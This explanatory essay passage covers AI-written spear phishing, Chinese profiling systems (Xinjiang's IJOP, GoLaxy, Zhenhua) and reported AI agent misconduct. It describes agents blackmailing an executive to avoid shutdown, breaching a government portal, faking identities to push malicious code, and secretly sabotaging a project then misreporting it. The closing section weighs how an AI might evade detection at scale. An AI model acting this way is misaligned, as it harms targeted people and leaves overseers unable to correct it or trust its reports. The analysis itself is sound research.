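Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent spear phishing emails to 101 participants in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. An AI system gathered information about each target and wrote the tailored emails without human help.

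| Emails | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary phishing emails | 12% |
| Tailored by human experts | 54% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% |
| Tailored by AI with human help | 56% |

The AI matched the experts and got four and a half times as many clicks as the arbitrary emails. With around 25 people in each group, the AI's true click rate could be from about 35% to 75%, but the difference from the arbitrary emails' 12% is too large to explain by chance.

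The 42-point difference in click rates doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because the tailored emails may also have been better written than the arbitrary ones. A fair test would compare them with the best single email that the same AI could write for everybody. If 40% of people clicked the link in that email, personal data would have added only 14 points. The trial also counted clicks, and someone who clicks a link may stop before handing over anything valuable.

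*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that earlier research generally found tailored attacks more effective than untargeted ones. In its own experiment, participants judged how suspicious AI-written emails looked, because testing the emails on the people they were written for would raise serious ethical problems.

Personal records probably matter more for deception than for political persuasion. The arguments for a policy are much the same for everyone, so an AI can find them without knowing who is listening, but a false message has to fit the recipient's life. A stranger posing as Ana's colleague needs to know who her colleagues are and what they're working on. The stranger could also use a map of her ties to work out whose name she is likely to trust.

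An attacker has less need for this information if any victim will do. If clicks are independent, five tailored emails with a 54% success rate each have a 98% chance of fooling at least one person (1 − 0.46⁵), compared with 47% for five arbitrary emails. Sending 25 arbitrary emails raises the chance to 96%. An attacker who needs only one employee of a large company can therefore make up for poor data by sending more emails, as long as nobody raises the alarm first.

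That doesn't work when the attacker needs one particular person. Musulan and colleagues give the example of John Podesta, a senior figure in Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, whose private information became a national controversy after a phishing attack. If the warehouse company wants to read Ana's messages, sending the same crude email to the rest of the town hall won't help much. It has to deceive Ana, probably within a few attempts, and knowing about Ben could determine whether it succeeds.

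## Two Chinese systems built on personal profiles

Trials of persuasion and phishing each test one step of the scenario, but two Chinese organisations have tried several steps together. Police in Xinjiang, in the far north-west of China, used a data system to choose people for investigation and detention. The company GoLaxy compiled profiles of people in Taiwan and the United States, apparently for propaganda. People ran both projects and decided their purposes.

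### Which records the police joined

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. In late 2016 the authorities began detaining them in large numbers, and by 2019, according to credible estimates, up to a million people were in "political education" camps. The government calls the camps vocational centres and says they prevent terrorism. One of the government's main tools was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which a state-owned military contractor built for the police.

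Human Rights Watch (2019), in *China's Algorithms of Repression*, analysed a copy of the phone app that officers used to communicate with the platform. A security firm took the app apart to examine its forms and alerts. The researchers never logged in or reached the central system, so their analysis shows what officers were told to do through the app, but not how often they did it.

The platform collected data from street cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries, electricity meters, petrol stations and "Wi-Fi sniffers", which record the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Officials added what they learned on home visits, such as a person's height, blood type, bank account and relatives' phone numbers.

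Linking these records was much easier than matching anonymous posts to names, because the state had made sure that nearly all of them carried a national identity number. Drivers had to swipe an identity card before they could buy petrol, and scanners at some checkpoints secretly copied the identifiers of people's phones as they walked through. A company or an AI system could copy the software but couldn't make millions of people swipe their cards.

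### How suspicion spread to relatives

The app gave officers a list of 36 types of people to look out for, including unofficial imams, people who had stopped using a smartphone, and people who seldom used their front door. The central system also sent alerts, for example when a household used an unusual amount of electricity or a phone dropped off the network.

Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules, such as investigating when the person driving a car isn't its registered owner. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) quotes an intelligence contractor, James Mulvenon, who describes a far more ambitious system, a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgement with AI. Human Rights Watch's account has better evidence because it is based on the app itself. But an alert would look the same to an officer whether a simple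 rule or a complex model had produced it, so we can't tell from the app what the central system was doing.

Many of the rules concerned social ties. All twelve kinds of "problematic" individual listed in the code are people related to someone else, such as a person who has gone abroad, can't be contacted or has started using a new phone number. If Ben lived in Xinjiang and changed his number, the platform could send an officer to ask Ana why. One of the 36 types covers the followers, and the followers' followers, of people associated with six religious scholars and intellectuals. That is two hops, the limit President Obama set for searches of US call records.

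Following ties in this way creates a lot of work. Suppose 1% of the 13 million got a new number in one month and the platform listed five relatives for each. Officers would have 650,000 people to question, more than three for each of the 200,000 officials the region had sent to visit homes. One official complained that colleagues' eyes were red from keeping up with the platform's demands.

A former detainee whom Human Rights Watch calls Nur said his family's identity cards had set off alarms at checkpoints ever since the police took him away. The police explained that the whole family was on a blacklist.

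### One week's list

In 2019 the ICIJ published the China Cables, leaked documents that include a manual for running the camps and four short bulletins about the platform. The Chinese government called them "pure fabrication and fake news". Mulvenon, who specialises in authenticating such documents, judged that they matched the official templates exactly.

The most informative document is the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017). It reports what happened to the 24,412 "suspicious persons" whose names the platform sent to officials in four southern prefectures between 19 and 25 June 2017.

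| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Officials could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

(The last row is what remains after subtracting the others. Some of the local figures in the English translation don't add up, so small differences may be copying errors.)

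If the 5,508 are left out, officials detained 87% of the people on the list, either in camps or on criminal charges. This figure mostly measures how readily officials acted on a name, not the platform's precision. Calculating precision would require knowing how many of these people had really planned violence, and officials weren't trying to find out. According to the ICIJ, they had instructions to detain people unless they could rule out suspicion.

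Turning the list into detentions took force at every stage. When a checkpoint recognised someone on a list, the app offered officers three responses: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. A week after police released a man called Alim as innocent, he set off an alarm when he walked into a shopping mall. Officers took him to the station, told him that the list changed every day, and advised him to avoid public places.

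The platform also affected people it never flagged. Many former residents told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to neighbours or relatives because they didn't know which words or apps the authorities had banned. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst whom the ICIJ interviewed, considers this uncertainty part of the design. The uncertainty gave the state influence over a whole population without the need for personal messages or accurate profiles.

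### Errors in the lists

Bulletin No. 14 lists six problems officials had when they tried to check the names. Some people had moved away. Some phones had no real name attached, or the wrong one. Some people were using another person's identity card, and some cards belonged to people who had died. Public officials and students were "difficult to handle", and other people couldn't be identified.

Most of these are failures of record linkage, even though the state issues every identity card and can stop anyone to inspect it. *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) counts at least 4,122 people who had used the same card to open and close an account three or more times. The platform treated this as a clue, though it could also mean that a person was looking for a cheaper phone plan.

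To fix faulty records, Bulletin No. 14 tells local officials to make more visits, enter homes, question people thoroughly and send the answers back to the platform. It calls the people who are hard to check "risks within risks", so a faulty record made a person more suspect.

One family's case shows how an error could lead people to do things that are then used as evidence against them. An official called a woman and asked how long she had had her phone number. When she said eleven years, he said it was seven and accused her of lying. She hung up in fright, then used her son's identity card to get a new SIM card. Two days later, the authorities detained them both for buying the SIM card and using it to call her daughter abroad.

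The government says that Xinjiang had no terrorist attacks in the three years after its measures began. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the platform picked the right people. Mass detention and a dense network of checkpoints might prevent attacks even if officials chose the detainees at random. Another bulletin ordered officials to screen almost 2 million users of a file-sharing app called Zapya for links to terrorist groups. A test that wrongly flagged only 1% of them would implicate nearly 20,000 innocent people.

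### The platform since 2017

Two later leaks concern the detainees. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes a list of over 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture. The platform had apparently flagged them, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to camps. Zenz (2020), in *The Karakax List*, analysed a leaked document that gives a county's reasons for interning 311 people. It contains personal details of more than 3,000 people, or about nine others for every detainee.

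It is unclear whether the platform still works as it did in 2017. The recent evidence is mainly about equipment and policy. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) uses government and company records to trace surveillance purchases in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and finds the same architecture in all four. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that Kondi's study draws on more than 300,000 procurement records. Such records are good evidence that the state is still buying these systems, but they don't show how many people a system flags or what happens to them.

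Asianet Newsable's *ETGE urges global action on China's 'coercive' system in Xinjiang* reports an exile group's account of a February 2026 meeting where officials called for faster work on an "integrated prevention-and-control" system. The group campaigns against Chinese rule, but its account is consistent with the purchases.

Police elsewhere in China have ordered similar tools. The digital newsletter of Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) describes a leaked platform that a developer made for police in Zhangjiakou, near Beijing, to track foreigners. It seems to be a demonstration version, but it contains real people's records. Sophia Yan, a former correspondent for *The Telegraph*, found her passport number in it, 78 sightings of her at one intersection, and a graph of her associates. This shows that the developer could build such a graph, but not that the police have used one.

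### GoLaxy's profiles and artificial personas

A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, according to Defense One (2025). The company's documents indicate that it has worked with senior figures in Chinese intelligence, the Communist Party and the military, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls it. GoLaxy presents itself as a firm that monitors social media.

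In August 2025 two researchers at Vanderbilt University, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, described about 400 pages of the company's internal documents. Axios couldn't verify the documents at the time because the researchers hadn't released them (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). Goldstein and Benson have since put them online in *The GoLaxy Documents*. Other people can now check whether the documents look genuine, but even genuine documents can exaggerate what a company can do.

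The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro. As The Record and Lawfare explain it, the system would work in three stages:

1. Collect millions of data points a day from social media.
2. Build psychological profiles of the people in the data.
3. Use a language model to write messages that suit each profile, and post them from artificial personas, accounts that pose as real people and keep up a consistent character.

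This is close to the scenario of an AI that tailors its messages to everyone. SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* adds that the system maps networks and uses models such as those from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The strongest evidence concerns the profiles. An essay by Goldstein and Benson, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), reports that GoLaxy had files on at least 117 members of the US Congress and over 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. (The Record says all 117 were Republicans, but the essay does not.) For Taiwan, the company had profiles of more than 5,000 accounts and maps of how government institutions were organised, with their political leanings, attitudes to China and GPS coordinates.

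A file on a member of Congress is fairly easy to compile, because members vote, speak and campaign in public under their own names. Such a file doesn't show that GoLaxy could profile Ana equally well, let alone Ben.

The evidence that the company used its system is weaker. The researchers conclude from the documents that GoLaxy ran campaigns in Hong Kong during the protests of 2020 and in Taiwan before the election of January 2024. GoLaxy denied providing technical support for activities in either place. The researchers write that active use appears to have been confined to the Indo-Pacific, and they treat operations in the United States as a possibility. Some news reports went further and described American politicians as targets of covert operations, but a profile alone doesn't show that anyone sent its subject a message.

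DeepSeek was founded in 2023, so its models can't have written anything for the 2020 Hong Kong campaign. Whatever GoLaxy did there was probably more like ordinary propaganda from fake accounts than the system described in the documents.

### What nobody has measured

No published figures show how many real people saw messages from GoLaxy's personas, how many believed them, or whether tailored messages worked better than a single good one would have. As in the Cambridge Analytica case, none of the accounts of the work mentions a control group that could have shown whether tailoring helped.

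The result of the Taiwanese election is weak evidence of whether the campaign worked. Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing most opposed, won the presidency, but his party lost its majority in parliament. Both might have happened without any campaign.

The trials of AI persuasion are also a poor guide, because an artificial persona first has to get a stranger's attention. But they suggest that the psychological profile, the part of GoLaxy's system that alarmed people most, might do little to make political messages more persuasive.

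Goldstein and Benson worry about what a company that can profile politicians could do to ordinary citizens. Their concern is reasonable, since language models have made it easy to write to each person separately. But they are predicting what the technology will allow, and the documents don't show that GoLaxy had achieved it.

### The Zhenhua Data leak

An earlier Chinese collection of profiles included family ties. Zhenhua Data, a Shenzhen company founded in 2017, compiled what it called the Overseas Key Information Database. An anonymous source passed a copy to Christopher Balding, an American academic, who published an analysis with the Australian security firm Internet 2.0 in September 2020.

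DW's *Data leak exposes China's new 'hybrid warfare'* reports that the database covers 2.4 million people and 650,000 organisations, with material from 2.3 billion news articles and 2.1 billion social media posts. Those totals match the claims on Zhenhua's website. The analysts had far fewer records to work with, about 250,000 according to Free Malaysia Today's *Data of 1,400 Malaysians among millions exposed in covert Chinese intel leak* (2020), or around a tenth of the total. The people in them included some 52,000 Americans and 35,000 Australians, according to CPO Magazine, and ranged from national leaders to people with hardly any public profile.

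The records listed addresses, dates of birth, marital status, political associations and relatives, SecAlerts reports. Most of this came from open sources such as Facebook and LinkedIn, though some appeared to come from bank records or job applications. The names of a politician's children would help someone threaten or impersonate them. But a list of relatives, like the Dutch registers, doesn't show who is close to whom.

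Balding and his co-author Robert Potter argued that the database was a tool for "information warfare and influence targeting", a phrase quoted in CSET's *Data leak shows Chinese firm compiled data social media posts of millions*. Their reading is plausible, because Zhenhua reportedly had the Communist Party and the army as clients, but they inferred the purpose from the database's contents and the company's customers. A company can fill a database with names copied from the web and sell it as intelligence. Nobody has tested how accurate these records were or shown that a client used them to influence anyone.

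### Coercion at home and persuasion abroad

The Xinjiang police wanted to control people they could stop in the street, whereas GoLaxy's system was meant to change people's opinions without its operators ever meeting them. The table compares what is known about each step.

| Step | Xinjiang platform | GoLaxy | Zhenhua Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the records | Documented for most of a region | Profiles in its own files | Documented, mostly from public sources |
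| Link them to persons | Documented, with many errors | Easy for politicians, unknown for others | Done, but accuracy unknown |
| Map the ties | Relatives and some contacts | Claimed | Relatives of some people |
| Predict behaviour | Rules that nobody has tested | Claimed | No evidence |
| Influence people | Documented, by force | Campaigns reported and denied, effect unknown | No evidence |

The Xinjiang system has by far the strongest record on the last step, but it relied on coercion. Officers didn't need to know what would persuade someone, because they could lock the person up. An AI acting for itself has no officers, so it could more easily copy GoLaxy's method.

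An AI that gained control of a platform like the one in Xinjiang would be the exception. Officials there were detaining most of the people on the platform's lists, so whoever could add a name might have someone detained without persuading anybody. None of the leaked documents suggests that this has happened, and it would require a state that had built the checkpoints and trained its officials to act on the lists.

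Neither system had to be accurate to be useful to its owner. Xinjiang's officials could detain the wrong person without answering to an independent court, and a propagandist who misjudges a stranger wastes only one message. The users of both systems could therefore rely on poor profiles for years without learning how inaccurate they were.

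## AI agents that used personal information against people

People chose whom to detain in Xinjiang, and people decided what GoLaxy would build. An AI acting for itself would have to turn personal information against someone without anyone asking it to. Since 2025, researchers have seen language models do this in fictional tests, and in 2026 AI agents also acted against real people. (An agent is a language model with tools, such as email or web search, that works through many steps on its own.)

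### An affair in a company mailbox

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of how AI agents behave when a company's plans conflict with the agents' goals or threaten to end their work. The Decoder reports that the study tested 16 leading models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model managed email for a fictional company, had access to sensitive information, and could send messages without a person checking them.

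In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to shut the agent down and that he was having an extramarital affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, though nobody had told them to use that information.

Claude Opus 4 used personal information against people in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The original study gave the same figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. These were among the highest rates. Anthropic had already reported the behaviour when it released Claude 4. The programmer Simon Willison quotes that first report, in which the victim was an engineer, in his blog post about the study, *Agentic Misalignment*.

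The test includes all five steps of the scenario on a small scale, but the researchers completed the first two by giving the agent a mailbox of emails that already had names on them. The model only had to notice a tie that the executive wanted to hide, guess that he would give in, and write the threat. Unlike the AI in the persuasion trials, it didn't need to change his mind. The executive was fictional, so the rates measure how often models attempted blackmail, not how often it would work.

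### What set off the threats

The researchers also changed the scenario to find out what caused the threats. *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the agent's goal and the company's could cause harmful behaviour by itself. When the researchers removed both, the models behaved ethically. Explicitly telling the models not to blackmail anyone made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

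Critics thought the situation too contrived to reveal much. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming" with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when enthusiastic researchers read too much into what they saw. They point out that Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. In their view, a model in such a test is like an actor playing a gangster, whose performance doesn't predict how the actor will behave off stage.

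This criticism is right about frequency. A test that leaves blackmail as the only way out doesn't measure how often an ordinary office agent would try it. The complaint that such studies lack control conditions applies less here, because Anthropic compared versions with and without the pressure. The actor analogy also has a problem, because in the original study Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it stated that it was a test. A model that was merely playing along with an obvious test should have produced the opposite pattern, although a model's stated belief is weak evidence about what drives its behaviour.

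Anthropic's later explanation partly supports the critics. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4 treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools, so it had little to guide it when it was running a mailbox. In a related test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. But an agent that is only continuing a story can still send someone a threat if it has a working email account.

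### Newer models and other scenarios

Anthropic says that every Claude model starting with Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. But according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Haiku 4.5 often identified the scenarios as tests in its output, and Anthropic didn't trust the score to represent how the model would behave in a real situation.

Anthropic had also trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Their experiments on an older model suggest why. Training it on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in such scenarios reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, while examples that also explained the reasons reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller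 set of chats, in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and carried over better to other tests. Anthropic did not train its later models on scenarios resembling the test, so their blackmail rates of zero are more reassuring.

A small outside test found no blackmail either. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports no harmful actions in 48 runs of the blackmail scenario and a corporate-espionage scenario on four newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. This is modest evidence, because even if the true blackmail rate were 10%, the 24 blackmail runs would produce no blackmail about 8% of the time. In half of those 24 runs, the output also broke off before the model had finished deliberating. The paper suggests that developers now train their models to refuse these well-known scenarios, and says that a real test would need less public ones.

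In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote new scenarios for 14 recent models. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into voting a certain way. In another, it searched an ex-wife's files to compile a dossier for a divorce settlement, then removed the traces. The first case closely resembles what the warehouse company wants to do to Ana, but in both cases the model was helping a person who wanted the result.

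While working on a fictional founder's laptop, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found that he was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. In some runs, it helped him conceal the payment. In another, it used his private files against him without being asked. It told the lawyer handling the company's closure what it had found and, although the founder had told it to stop, warned the investors too. It was trying to protect the people he was deceiving.

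Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios until they found failures, so these cases are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. They do suggest that a person who wants an AI accomplice can choose between models, since DeepSeek V4 altered the founder's records in all 20 of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none.

### Invented supporters for a real piece of code

The first clear case of an AI agent using personal information against a real person occurred in July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory, was testing the hacking skills of seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, each agent had to solve a challenge in a simulated network. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

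Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, although most of the activity came from one agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Anyone can propose changes to such a project, and volunteers called maintainers decide which to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code.

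The agent carried out two of the five steps: it obtained some public information about the maintainers, and it tried, unsuccessfully, to influence one of them. It hardly needed to link records, because the maintainers' work on the project was public. There is no sign that it mapped anyone's ties or made more than a crude guess about what would persuade the maintainer. It invented supporters instead of finding a friend of his to deliver the message. A manipulator can do that without an archive, as long as the target doesn't check who the supporters are.

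The Record reports that a GitHub user publicly identified the code as malicious. The agent then rewrote the history of its changes, claimed it had included the malicious part by accident, and arranged more fake endorsements, but the maintainer still refused the code. On 28 July, three days after the first unauthorised actions, AISI's security team separately noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped every run within an hour. Its investigation found no resulting harm.

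As in the 2025 tests, the set-up was partly to blame. Mistakes in the instructions sometimes led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. AISI also can't tell to what extent the agent believed the maintainer was part of the exercise. But agents broke the rules even in some runs where they had everything they needed. The testers also hadn't planted the maintainer for an agent to use, as they had the executive's affair.

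### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name and accusing him of "gatekeeping".

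Shambaugh wrote at the time that the agent had gone through his past code contributions to portray him as a hypocrite and had searched the web for personal information about him. It had also made up some details. The agent tried to shame him in public with information anyone could have looked up. It made no private threat, and it apparently found no secret.

It is uncertain whether a person directed the attack. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. The operator claimed to have given the agent only short replies, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down, but also to avoid leaking private information.

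Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He points out that the code change, the attack and a later apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity, and that the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. However, the operator is anonymous and no outsider has seen the full logs. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls Rathbun an "alleged" agent and notes that people had posed as bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

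The odds seem reasonable, but the victim estimated them from incomplete records. Lynch and colleagues describe the agent as autonomous without mentioning this doubt. Shambaugh argues that whether the agent acted on its own matters little to future victims, because personalised harassment has become easy either way. The question is still important for judging what an AI would do unasked.

Shambaugh noticed the attack because it was public and aimed at him. He didn't reverse his refusal, so the attempt to influence him failed, though it could still have damaged his reputation. The agent remained active for six days after the post, and stopped only after the operator had come forward and Shambaugh had asked for a shutdown.

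### Files on an Australian Medicare portal

A third event involved records but no known attempt to influence anyone. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get unpublished data from one health agency, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

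Australia's deputy prime minister said the portal held combined statistics, not individual patients' records, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. OpenAI also found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information. The agent therefore completed only part of the first step. It obtained data that no operator had given it, but as far as anyone knows, the data wasn't about identifiable people.

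Nobody is known to have stopped the agent at the time. OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of past runs and had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. On 10 September the team emailed an Australian government inbox that receives security tips, and staff found the message the next day. The government's own systems had not detected the breach.

### What a plan across millions would demand

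The agent in Anthropic's test needed only one secret about one man, and it learned both his identity and the secret from a single mailbox. Manipulating millions of people over a long period would be a different kind of task, especially for an AI without the support of a company or state.

Storage would be the easiest part. A bare map of the world's ties would fit on a single hard drive, but it would soon be out of date. If the AI collected 1,000 new words a day about each of 8 billion people, at six bytes a word, it would have to store 48 terabytes a day, or about 17,500 terabytes a year. A large data centre could hold this, but an AI acting alone would have to rent or steal the space. It would also have to move more than four gigabits of data every second without anyone questioning the traffic. Traffic from one test made AISI's staff suspicious.

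Reading all that text would take much more computing power. A rough rule for language models is

operations = 2 × parameters × tokens

A token is a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long, so eight trillion words are about 10.7 trillion tokens. A model that processes text using 100 billion parameters, which are numbers stored inside it, would need about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to read them. A powerful AI chip in practice performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, so the AI would need about 60,000 such chips to read that much text every day. Identifying the people behind anonymous accounts would add a few dollars per profile.

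A large AI company has enough chips for this. An AI acting alone would have to take chips from owners who pay for the electricity and would notice the missing capacity. But reading the same amount about each of 1,000 officials would take one chip only about 11 minutes a day, which an AI could hide far more easily.

An AI that writes to people would be harder to keep secret than one that only reads. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for weeks, whereas strangers helped expose the agent in the AISI tests within days. If an AI approached a million people a month and only one in 10,000 reported something odd, that would still produce 100 reports. Many would probably be lost among complaints about ordinary scams, and the people who made them would have no reason to suspect a common source. But an investigator who traced a few reports to the same source could expose the whole operation.

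The AI would also have to keep the same aim for years. None of these agents showed any sign of that. Their aims were limited to avoiding a shutdown, getting some code accepted or answering a question about medical spending. GPT-5.5 helped the fictional founder in some runs and worked against him in others, so thousands of copies of one model might undermine each other. MJ Rathbun could edit the files that held its memory and personality, and Shambaugh thinks its character may have drifted as it did so. Developers also retrain and replace their models. Anthropic took only a few months to produce a Claude model that no longer resorted to blackmail in its test.

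Agents can pass work on to other agents, though. In the AISI tests, one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. A series of agents with no shared memory could perhaps continue a plan this way, although people could also find the messages.

An AI inside a company like Hibbard's Omniscience would avoid most of these difficulties. It could use the company's records and chips, and its messages would look like normal business. It would still have to hide its purpose from the people it worked for. In 11 of 20 runs of one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with a research project it objected to. In one of these runs, it reported that everything had gone normally, but it admitted what it had done when the project leader asked whether it had left any changes out of its report.
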